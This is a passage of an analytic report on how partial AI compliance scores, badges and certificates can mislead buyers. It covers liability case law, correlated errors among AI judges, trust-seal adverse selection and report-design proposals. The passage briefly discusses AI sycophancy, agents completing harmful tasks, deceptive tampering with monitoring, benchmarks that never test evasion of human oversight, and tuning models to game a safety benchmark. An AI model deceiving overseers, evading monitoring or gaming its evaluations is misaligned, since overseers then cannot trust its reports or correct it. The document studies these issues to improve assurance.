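In the Australian case *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council*, local councils had lost most of the money they put into a constant proportion debt obligation, a complex and volatile investment arranged by the bank ABN Amro. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had no contract with the investors, had given the product its highest rating, AAA. That rating was an opinion on whether the investment would pay what it promised, not on whether it suited a council. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld a ruling that S&P had breached a duty of care to investors and misled them, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

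According to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, the duty was based mainly on S&P's knowledge that potential investors would rely on its opinion. The trial judge had also found that S&P took a crucial volatility figure from ABN Amro without calculating it. An automated compliance checker does something similar when it bases a score on whatever its user types in.

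S&P pointed to its disclaimers of liability for losses from relying on the rating. Mondaq's *Rating Agency's Duty of Care to Investors Upheld in Australia* reports that, in the court's view, S&P conveyed by issuing the rating that it had reasonable grounds for it and had produced it with reasonable care. The disclaimer in S&P's pre-sale report did not apply to that message. Similarly, a vendor that prints "not legal advice" may still imply that it has a reasonable basis for saying "100% compliant".

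The decision may not help every buyer. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that a duty of care is much harder to establish for simpler products, and for investors who can assess the risk themselves or pay an adviser to do it. A vendor would say that any company can count the tests in a compliance report, which is a good argument if the report lists them but a poor one if the buyer received only a badge.

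### SolarWinds and the claim to follow a framework

The American software company SolarWinds posted a "Security Statement" on its website, which claimed that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a different guide from the AI RMF, and described its access controls and password rules. No outside assessor had certified these claims. After hackers attacked the company, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued it in October 2023.

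The SEC relied partly on SolarWinds' own assessments under the NIST framework. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), SolarWinds had scored itself on a scale of 0 to 5 in five areas and, for multiple years, gave itself 0 or 1 in several of them. Its public claim to follow the framework did not include these scores.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the claims about the Security Statement proceed. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* recounts that, if the SEC's allegations were true, the statements about access controls and passwords were misleading "by a wide margin". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) notes that the judge analyzed only those two subjects, so the NIST claim survived without a detailed ruling.

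That left open what a company means when it claims to follow a framework. The company could argue that it follows a voluntary guide if it measures itself against it, however low its scores. A customer would more likely assume that the company had most of the safeguards in place. A supplier's claim that it "uses the NIST AI RMF" is ambiguous in the same way if the supplier has only run a partial checker.

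SolarWinds had written the Security Statement for customers, but Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* points out that such language can support a securities claim if it stays on a public website. The company had also warned investors in stark terms about cyberattacks. According to JD Supra, the judge thought this warning could not have misled a reasonable investor, but the Security Statement easily could have. The accurate warning therefore did not defeat the claim about the Security Statement.

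The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion" and cannot bring it again (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. Even an SEC win would have left some of a buyer's questions unanswered, because the SEC, unlike a private claimant, does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement and lost money.

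### The suit against Mercor, Delve and Berrie AI

A 2026 lawsuit involves a disputed compliance certificate and a long chain of companies. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, used LiteLLM, a free software library from a company the suit names as Berrie AI. On 27 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor confirmed four days later that the attack had affected it, and hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data.

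Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, Delve and Berrie AI in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas on behalf of a proposed class (case 6:26-CV-00143-H). Law360's *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, a list of one lawyer's cases, dates the suit to 5 April 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance news site, describes that day's filing as a first amended complaint.

According to the site's account, the plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated compliance reports and that LiteLLM obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. (ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security.) LiteLLM then allegedly displayed the certifications to users such as Mercor as evidence of strong security. After the attack, LiteLLM left Delve and announced it would seek new certification through a competitor. The plaintiffs argue that LiteLLM was implicitly admitting the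 old certifications were inadequate, though a company might also switch to reassure its customers.

The suit also accuses Mercor of making contractors install software that took screenshots of their work, and of supplying the resulting data to unnamed AI companies. No court had found any of the defendants liable when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case in April 2026.

The claim against Delve has a reliance problem. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and if anyone relied on LiteLLM's certifications, it was probably Mercor, which is itself a defendant. Under section 552, the plaintiffs would have to show that they relied on the information and belonged to a limited group that Delve meant to inform or knew would receive it. They might do better to argue, as the implant patients did, that the certificate kept an unsafe product in use, although that argument succeeded under French law and against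 a body with statutory duties.

They would also have to prove causation. The attackers got in by compromising the credentials that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions. A genuine audit might have led the company to protect those credentials better, or might have missed the weakness. Three other suits over the breach, filed in California, name only Mercor and do not raise this question.

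### Applying the rules to a "100%" score

None of these rulings dealt with software that scored an AI system, so a court hearing such a case would have to reason from them by analogy. Such a case could involve the system from the earlier example, which passed 16 tests under a framework with 40 requirements. The assessment vendor's badge reads "100% compliant", but its terms of service say the result is not legal advice. A buyer in England pays £400,000 for the system and later finds that it fails an untested requirement on human oversight. Fixing this costs £150,000. The system's supplier is bankrupt, so the buyer sues the vendor.

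The buyer would argue that the badge is a half-truth because it names the framework without showing that 24 requirements are missing. The vendor would answer that a percentage from a testing tool obviously refers to its tests. On the wording alone, the buyer seems to have the better argument, but evidence of how ordinary buyers read the badge would help.

The arguments on duty are more evenly balanced. The vendor designed the badge for sales pages, so it knew buyers would use it to make this kind of decision, much as S&P knew investors would use its rating. But anyone on the internet can see the badge. If 500 buyers each lost £150,000, the vendor would face claims of £75 million over a tool that might cost £2,000 a year, which is the kind of exposure that worried Cardozo. The buyer's position would be much stronger if the supplier had entered the buyer's name in the software and had the result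 sent directly to the buyer.

The vendor would use the same £75 million to argue that its disclaimer was reasonable. The buyer could reply that the vendor might have avoided most of the risk, at almost no cost, by printing "16 of 40 requirements tested" on the badge. A court might also ask whether the buyer could have obtained the list of tests or hired its own assessor. If the buyer had compliance staff who asked no questions, an English court could find the vendor liable but reduce the damages for the buyer's carelessness. A reduction of half would leave £75,000.

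On causation, the buyer must first show that it would have acted differently if it had known about the 24 untested requirements. Its own purchasing records could defeat this claim. If it had bought a similar system the month before, based on a report that disclosed it covered only 15 of 40 requirements, the missing tests evidently didn't deter it.

The vendor could then argue that the loss had nothing to do with its work. In *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have avoided and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable for that injury. The vendor would say that it examined 16 requirements correctly and that the loss came from a requirement outside those 16. The buyer would say that the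 badge covered the whole framework, as if the doctor had declared the mountaineer fit in every respect. The answer depends on what "100% compliant" meant, which also determines whether the badge was misleading.

If the badge had read "16 of 40 requirements tested, all passed", the buyer would probably lose at the first question. Because it read only "100%", the vendor's best defence is that it owed this buyer no duty. A solvent supplier would not have that defence. Under the UK's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a supplier that wins a contract with a false statement must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, which would be difficult if it had seen the list of 16 tests.

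## How separate misreadings could produce shared overconfidence

A lawsuit over the hiring program would concern one buyer who misread one score. When many buyers misread scores for unrelated reasons, some trust a system too much and others too little, so their mistakes partly cancel out. The larger worry is that many parties trust deployed AI systems too much for the same reason, so buyers, insurers and investors who each believe they have checked a system could all be wrong about it at once.

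Shared overconfidence requires that confidence be too high on average and that the errors have a common cause. A common cause alone could just as well make everyone too cautious. Shared testing tools make errors coincide, and selection pushes them towards overconfidence. A chain of assessments, each relying on the one before, can do both if the first result was favourable.

### When an insurer and an investor cite the same test

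ElevenLabs sells AI voice agents, which talk to customers and can act on a company's behalf. According to ElevenLabs, its agents went through 5,835 technical tests to earn a certificate called AIUC-1, and that certificate made it possible to insure them. The certificate and the insurance policy therefore depend on the same tests, but a customer who sees both might count them as two separate judgments.

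The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certificate in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC collect the other evidence and write the reports. AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to test well because it would directly bear losses on certified agents. The insurance policy is therefore some evidence of how far AIUC trusts its own tests, but it is not a second examination of the agent.

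Counting one assessment several times can make a large difference. In the earlier example of a report used as a filter, one good report raised the chance that a supplier was sound from 60% to 74%. Suppose an investor sees the report, an insurer's decision to cover the program and a large customer's approval of it. If the investor treats these as three independent reports, they will put the chance at 91%, but if the insurer and the customer only read the same report, the chance is still 74%.

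Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, using estimates from four computers. They saw computer A's estimate directly. Three intermediaries each averaged A's estimate with one other computer's and passed on the result. In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three and get the correct average, 7.75. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen got about 9.9, because A's 12 had gone into all of them.

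The researchers scored each person from 0, for fully accounting for the overlap between the numbers, to 1, for taking them at face value. In Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix, the median is 0.68 for this group and 0.05 for a group that saw the four original estimates. Higher pay barely lowered the median (to 0.65), but a simpler version of the task lowered it to 0. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) therefore give complexity a central role in the published article. Participants also knew exactly how the numbers overlapped. An investor often won't know which test an insurer relied on, so double-counting is probably harder to avoid.

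Double-counting made people too optimistic when computer A's estimate was high and too pessimistic when it was low, with no bias on average. The error persisted when participants traded assets using the same kind of information, and prices were too high in the rounds where double-counting would make traders optimistic. With compliance scores, double-counting is more likely to cause optimism than pessimism, because suppliers choose which scores to show and have little reason to forward a bad one.

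### One tool used on a hundred systems

Suppose 100 AI systems have a serious defect, and an assessment tool misses it in each system with probability 0.1. On average, 10 defective systems pass, whether or not the misses are related. The correlation r between misses on any two systems is 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if the tool catches the defect in either all the systems or none.

Each assessment contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance of the number missed. Each system also forms a pair with 99 others, and those pairs contribute another 99 × 0.09r per system. The variance is therefore

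100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99r)

| r | Average number missed | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 1 |

The last column is 100 divided by (1 + 99r). At r = 1, there is a 90% chance that the tool misses nothing and a 10% chance that it misses all 100 defects. A correlation of 0.3 could arise, for example, from a 3% chance that the tool misses all 100, a 27% chance that it misses none, and a 70% chance that its misses are independent, in which case it would usually miss about 10.

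An insurer covering all 100 systems could lose heavily by assuming that r is 0. If it sets aside money for the average number of failures plus two standard deviations, it would prepare for 16 failures under that assumption, but for 43 if r is 0.3. A regulator could make a similar mistake by treating a hundred clean results from one tool as a hundred independent confirmations. At r = 0.3, they carry about as much information about the tool's average miss rate as three independent results.

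In practice, r depends on why the tool misses defects. If it misses a defect because of an unlucky sample of test applications, the next system gets a fresh sample and r is close to 0. If the tool has no test for a defect that many systems share, it will miss that defect in all of them. There seems to be no published estimate of r for any compliance checker.

There is evidence that many tests share blind spots. The six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions on evading human oversight, so developers relying only on those six would all have left it untested. In their list of benchmarks cited by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was the only one that all five used. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known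 risks, mostly with fixed prompts, and that only 34% state which risks they leave out. A buyer who switched between benchmarks that test only for known risks could still miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The defects may be shared too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently at random. Part of that agreement is legitimate, because some applicants were a poor match for the job, but the models also made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

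### Second opinions from similar judges

A second checker would catch some of what the first missed if it made different mistakes. Many tools now use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers or a company's documents, and a vendor might reasonably use several judges and accept the majority verdict.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The majority's overall accuracy was 72.0%, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%.

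More accurate models can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving five smaller models two different prompts each, and found that together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with roughly 0.2 for the smaller models. On a set of safety questions, where the three averaged 71%, the correlation was 0.60. Combining leading and smaller models gave more independent information than either group alone, although on the general questions the majority vote of the three leading models was the most accurate.

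Running the same model again helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found in a forecasting experiment that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A supplier that repeats an assessment with the same tool and gets the same score has mostly learned that the tool is consistent.

These figures measure how often different judges err on the same item, so they are relevant to whether a second tool would catch the first one's misses. They are not estimates of r in the formula above, because r measures how often one tool errs on different systems.

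In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) questions what should count as too much agreement, since two models that both fail on hard questions will often agree even if neither depends on the other. Hossain and Kohli both tried to account for difficulty, and most of the correlation remained. The cause matters less to a buyer than to a researcher, because if a defect is hard for every judge to detect, a unanimous pass is still weak evidence that it is absent.

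Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It overrated the weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A vendor that uses a strong judge to grade weaker systems could therefore give most of its customers scores that are too high.

### Which suppliers seek a seal

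Suppliers choose whether to seek a certificate, and those with the most to hide may want one most. The best evidence comes from privacy seals on websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with and without the seals of two American organisations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. To find out which sites were untrustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to sites with fresh email addresses, installed their downloads, and recorded any spam or spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

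| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the reverse for TRUSTe, even when comparing only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. BBBOnLine's members did better, but three untrustworthy sites out of 287 are too few to be sure that its seal indicated trustworthiness.

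The two organisations charged similar maximum fees, so price doesn't explain the difference. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, which created a backlog. BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. TRUSTe's seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour.

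TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Edelman could still be right even if both statements are true, because a bad site can improve and remain worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not restrict spam or spyware. The seal may have accurately shown that a site met those rules while visitors took it as a sign of general good conduct, which is itself an expectation gap.

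No comparable study of AI seals seems to exist. The TRUSTe result suggests that such a study should start with certificates based on suppliers' own answers. An unusually strict certificate could instead attract more trustworthy suppliers.

Developers also choose which improvements to present as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They compared scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability across dozens of models. Capability correlated at 0.82 with scores on a test of moral knowledge and at 0.81 with scores on a test of avoiding common misconceptions. If developers and buyers rely on tests like these, every new generation of models will look safer, even if nobody has worked on safety.

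However, three common measures of bias correlated only weakly with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A high correlation also doesn't make an improvement fake, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence about risks, such as sycophancy, that can grow with capability.

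Buyers who each rely on a different safety test would make different mistakes about which model is safest, so they may not all be misled in the same direction. In a later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025, and three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, perhaps partly because it wasn't good enough to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe from unsafe records of agents' behaviour, it was the worst at recognising the safe ones.

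Wang and colleagues also found that a high score on R-Judge could be weak evidence of a model's ability to recognise danger. Of the benchmark's records, 52.7% are unsafe, and a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on its main measure. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. A developer could raise a model's score by tuning it to answer "unsafe" more often, without improving its ability to recognise danger.

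### The comparison with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest grades to many securities built from American mortgages, and many of these later collapsed in value. Zeltser calls this the closest precedent for AIUC-1, because the companies seeking a rating paid for it. The comparison also fits partial assessments because many readers relied on the same few assessors and had neither the data nor the time to repeat the work.

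The securities also depended on a mistake about correlation. Banks pooled mortgages and divided the income into slices (tranches), with the safest slice paid first. Suppose that slice loses money only if more than 20 of 100 loans default, and each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than 0.1%. If there is also a 3% chance that all the loans default together, as in the example of r = 0.3, the chance of a loss is just over 3%. A small error about r could therefore make a risky slice look safe. Nobody divides up the risks of assessed AI systems this way on a comparable scale, but an insurer with many similar policies has a related problem.

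Capital rules made the ratings more powerful than AI scores are now. Banks had to hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds could buy nothing else, so they needed the ratings whether or not they believed them. The legal credit for AI assessments described earlier is much narrower. If lawmakers extended it to partial scores, companies would have a similar reason to want a score even if they did not believe it.

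The customers also differ. A small number of banks arranged much of the mortgage business, so an agency that lost one of them lost a lot of income. A compliance checker's vendor probably has many small customers and can risk losing one, although it may still compete by making its tests easier to pass. The AI industry is more concentrated further up the supply chain, where a few developers provide the models that many products use.

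Losses on mortgage securities spread because banks had borrowed heavily and owed money to one another. A faulty hiring program can harm thousands of applicants and expose its users to lawsuits, but it won't bankrupt employers that never used it. Its faults may also last longer than those of mortgage securities, because missed payments are easy to count, while an employer that never interviews the applicants it rejects may not find out that it was wrong about them. The comparison therefore supports the worry about shared errors and weak incentives, but not a prediction of a sudden collapse.

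### What surveys have measured

No published study appears to have measured system-wide overconfidence from AI assessments. The closest evidence comes from surveys in which companies describe their own readiness for an audit. Firms that sell these audits ran the surveys.

Schellman, an American assurance firm that certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and audits for AIUC-1, commissioned a survey of 525 professionals at large US companies in April and May 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Of those surveyed, 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit immediately, while 27% called their governance programmes fully mature. Schellman wrote in its headline that 74% claim to be audit-ready and "Only 27% Actually Are". The survey doesn't show that only 27% are ready, because nobody audited the companies and a programme can pass an audit before it is fully mature.

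Only 57% of respondents in the survey had a formal AI governance policy, but 74% thought they could pass an audit, so at least 17% thought they could pass without a policy. By the same reasoning, at least 30% thought they could pass without procedures for AI incidents. Some of them were probably overconfident, though how many depends on what the audit would require.

A survey by Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, seems to show the opposite. Journal of Accountancy reports that 78% of businesses were not strongly confident of passing an outside audit of their AI governance in the next 90 days. Among businesses that had fully integrated AI, however, 74% were strongly confident. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since someone can believe their company would pass without being strongly confident. An audit firm can also use either result to sell its services, by warning confident companies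 that they are wrong and worried ones that they need help.

Both surveys asked companies about their own governance. To test the claim about shared overconfidence, researchers would need to ask buyers, insurers and investors involved with the same set of AI systems how likely each system is to meet its requirements, and then assess those systems in full. They could then see whether confidence was too high on average and whether the buyers, insurers and investors had all overestimated the same systems.

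### Whether no testing would be worse

Defenders of partial assessments can accept much of this and reply that the tests still find real faults. In the example of 100 defective systems, a tool that misses 10% stops 90 of them on average. With no testing, all 100 go into use. Even if r is 1, the worst result is a one-in-ten chance that all 100 go into use anyway. Some narrow tests also measure what they are supposed to. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm's results largely agreed with those of a separate test of whether models resist attempts to make them give harmful answers.

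Without assessments, buyers would rely more on sales demonstrations, a supplier's reputation and what other companies had bought, which can also mislead many people at once. DeepDelver's company, for example, chose Delve partly because better-known companies had chosen it.

The reply fails if a score replaces a better check. Suppose 100 buyers each used to examine a defective system themselves, with a 50% chance of finding the defect, so about 50 defective systems got through. If they all switch to the tool that misses 10%, the average falls to 10. If they switch to the one that misses 70%, it rises to 70, although every buyer now has a certificate. If r is 1, even the better tool has a 10% chance of letting all 100 defects through, which was practically impossible when the buyers checked separately. Neither the surveys nor the experiments on AI judges measured how often companies drop their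 own checks after seeing a score, so that frequency is unknown.

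## Report designs that could narrow the gap

If a report gives a score and also lists what nobody has tested, a buyer has less reason to drop its own checks. Several proposals would add this information to reports, or change who may write and read them.

| Design | What it changes for the reader | Part of Porter's gap it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the score | The reader sees which requirements remain untested | Deficient standards |
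| Version, deployment and expiry date | The reader can check whether the result applies to the product on sale | Unreasonable expectations |
| Graded assurance levels | The reader can see how thoroughly the assessor looked | Unreasonable expectations |
| Accreditation and competence rules | The assessor is more likely to know what to look for | Deficient performance |
| Independence | The assessor has less reason to favour the supplier | Deficient performance |
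| Restricted use | Only people who know what the tests cover receive the report | Unreasonable expectations |

The earlier example of deficient standards was the missing list of untested requirements. Expiry dates correct the expectation that a result will last indefinitely, levels correct the expectation that it is certain, and restricted use corrects the expectation that it suits every purpose. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these designs on people reading AI compliance results, so the case for them rests on auditing research and on reasoning about how each design should work.

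### Coverage before the score

Suppose the system that passed 16 tests under a framework with 40 requirements is a program called LoanSort, which screens loan applications. Its "100% compliant" badge could be replaced with this:

> This assessment tested LoanSort against 16 of the framework's 40 requirements, and LoanSort passed all 16. Eleven of the tests examined how the program behaves, and the other five only checked that a document exists. LoanSort may fail any of the 24 untested requirements, which include human oversight, security and record-keeping. The assessment software has no test for 21 of them, and it could not test the other three because the supplier did not provide its logs. The supplier paid for this assessment and ran the assessment software itself. The result applies to LoanSort 2.3 as set up for UK branches on 2 November 2026. It expires on 2 May 2027, or earlier if the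 supplier changes the model, its instructions or its data. The appendix lists all 40 requirements.

The badge and the specimen describe the same 16 passes. A buyer who sees only the badge has no reason to ask about human oversight, and may believe that LoanSort meets the whole framework, even though the chance of that was less than 5% under the earlier assumptions. The specimen leaves out the percentage because people can easily shorten "100% of the tests" to "100%" when copying it into a presentation.

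Many readers never finish a report, so the order of its contents matters. The specimen states its coverage in the first line, so a supplier that forwards only that line still passes the coverage on. "16 of 40 tested" is also short enough to fit on a badge.

The reasons for the omissions are useful too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI. Each report would list what the auditors excluded and why, for example because they lacked resources or the company denied them access. LoanSort's buyer could ask the supplier for the missing logs, but would need another assessor for the 21 requirements that have no test.

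The list would be easy to produce, but someone has to decide what counts as one requirement. If a vendor split each of its 16 tested requirements into three and left the other 24 whole, it could claim to test 48 of 72, and its coverage would rise from 40% to 67% without any new tests. A regulator or standards body could prevent this by publishing one numbered list for all vendors to use.

Vendors could also add superficial tests to raise the count. If LoanSort's checker covered the other 24 requirements only by looking for documents, it could print "40 of 40". On the earlier assumptions, passing all 40 checks would raise the chance of full compliance to only about 9%, compared with 25% if the checker tested every requirement properly. The specimen therefore counts document checks separately.

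### Results that expire

Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification", which would be valid only while its assumptions hold. Each certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the system, and which changes require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor completed the review.

An expiry date alone is a weaker safeguard. Paul and Nandy's advisory chatbot became noticeably less accurate within six weeks, so a certificate valid for a year could have been misleading for most of that time. But if each weekly rebuild of the chatbot's document collection ended the certificate, the owner would need 52 assessments a year. Software can easily repeat a fixed set of questions every week, but people can't review human oversight that often.

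Brundage and colleagues would vary the timing of assessments by subject. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing behaviour to automatic monitoring. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger recertification. If suppliers decide this, they have a reason to call most changes minor.

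A buyer who saved a PDF of the certificate also won't find out if it lapses. The proposal includes a public tracker of each company's recent audit conclusions, which would solve this for buyers who check it.

### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
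|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system from outside for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on one or more systems, with some access to their internals, company records and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
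| AAL-3, high | Work with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

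Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027 if enough investment began soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which would benefit from demand for such audits.

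The levels are meant to help readers judge which "abstraction errors" an audit has ruled out. An abstraction error is a wrong conclusion about the whole that comes from examining only a part. For example, auditors might correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal tool. They might also find that a model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but miss the harm it causes when it can use other software. The buyer who mistakes LoanSort's 16 passes for 40 makes the same kind of error.

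Readers can also misread levels, as the MBA students did with limited assurance. An AAL describes how thoroughly auditors looked, not how safe the company is, and auditors in an AAL-3 audit could conclude that the company's safeguards are terrible. If the level appeared alone on a badge, many people would probably assume a company with AAL-3 was safer than one with AAL-1. The names could mislead specialists too. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", a term auditors already use for a defined kind of engagement, yet according to the proposal itself, work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards.

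Low and Boo's experiment with contrasting statements suggests a partial remedy. An AAL-1 report could state that AAL-1 is the lowest of four levels and list what assessors would have examined at a higher level. The conclusion should appear beside the level every time.

The AAL scale doesn't suit most compliance checkers as it stands. Even an AAL-1 assessment could cost more than the product a buyer wants to assess, and a supplier running a checker alone wouldn't reach that level. A level also indicates how deep an assessment went but not what it covered, so a useful report would state both.

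### Rules for the certifiers

The standard ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation bodies, which assess the certifiers, can use both.

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, reproduces many of the clauses. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to a university degree, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. An auditor could meet the one-year AI requirement without ever having tested a model for bias. The rules address this partly by requiring the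 team as a whole to have the right technical skills.

A certifier must not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also must not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential information. If it can't do an adequate audit without that information, it must wait until the client grants access. A compliance checker that drops a test because the supplier uploaded nothing lacks this safeguard.

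Other clauses deal with misreading. The certificate must show its scope and expiry date and state that it does not authorise product labelling. Companies may not use the certifier's mark in a way that suggests their product is certified, and the certifier must act against misleading uses, if necessary by withdrawing the certificate. The general standard states that "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit". That sentence would help LoanSort's buyer more than any other, but it appears in the instructions to certifiers, and the rules quoted in the checklist do not require it on the certificate.

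Certifiers are already working under these rules. UKAS, the British accreditation body, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* that it has finished its pilot programme and is taking applications. By March 2026, BSI had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026). This shows that the rules are workable, but not that they have made audits more accurate or buyers less likely to misread certificates.

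ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers of management systems, so it does not apply to vendors of compliance software. ISO allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, which could lead to a mark for the AI product itself. Such a mark would be closer to what buyers want to know if the scheme also tested the product.

### Independence and restricted use

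The hiring program's vendor wrote the tests and the supplier ran them. An independent assessor could check whether the tests detect real faults and whether the supplier's answers are true. For the largest AI developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that fees never depend on the result. They consider this insufficient because an auditor may still hope for repeat business, and they want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Because there are so few frontier companies, they also doubt that auditors could meet the usual limits on income from one client, often 10% or 15% of fees.

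Vendors of compliance checkers have a different conflict of interest. Tao and colleagues found that several of the organisations behind free checkers also advertise legal advice or compliance platforms. Such a vendor might gain from an alarming result, because it sends the user to the paid service. Separating testing from advice would reduce this problem, but it would not stop vendors that charge for badges from gaining by giving favourable results. Independent assessors who all use the same software would also miss the same problems.

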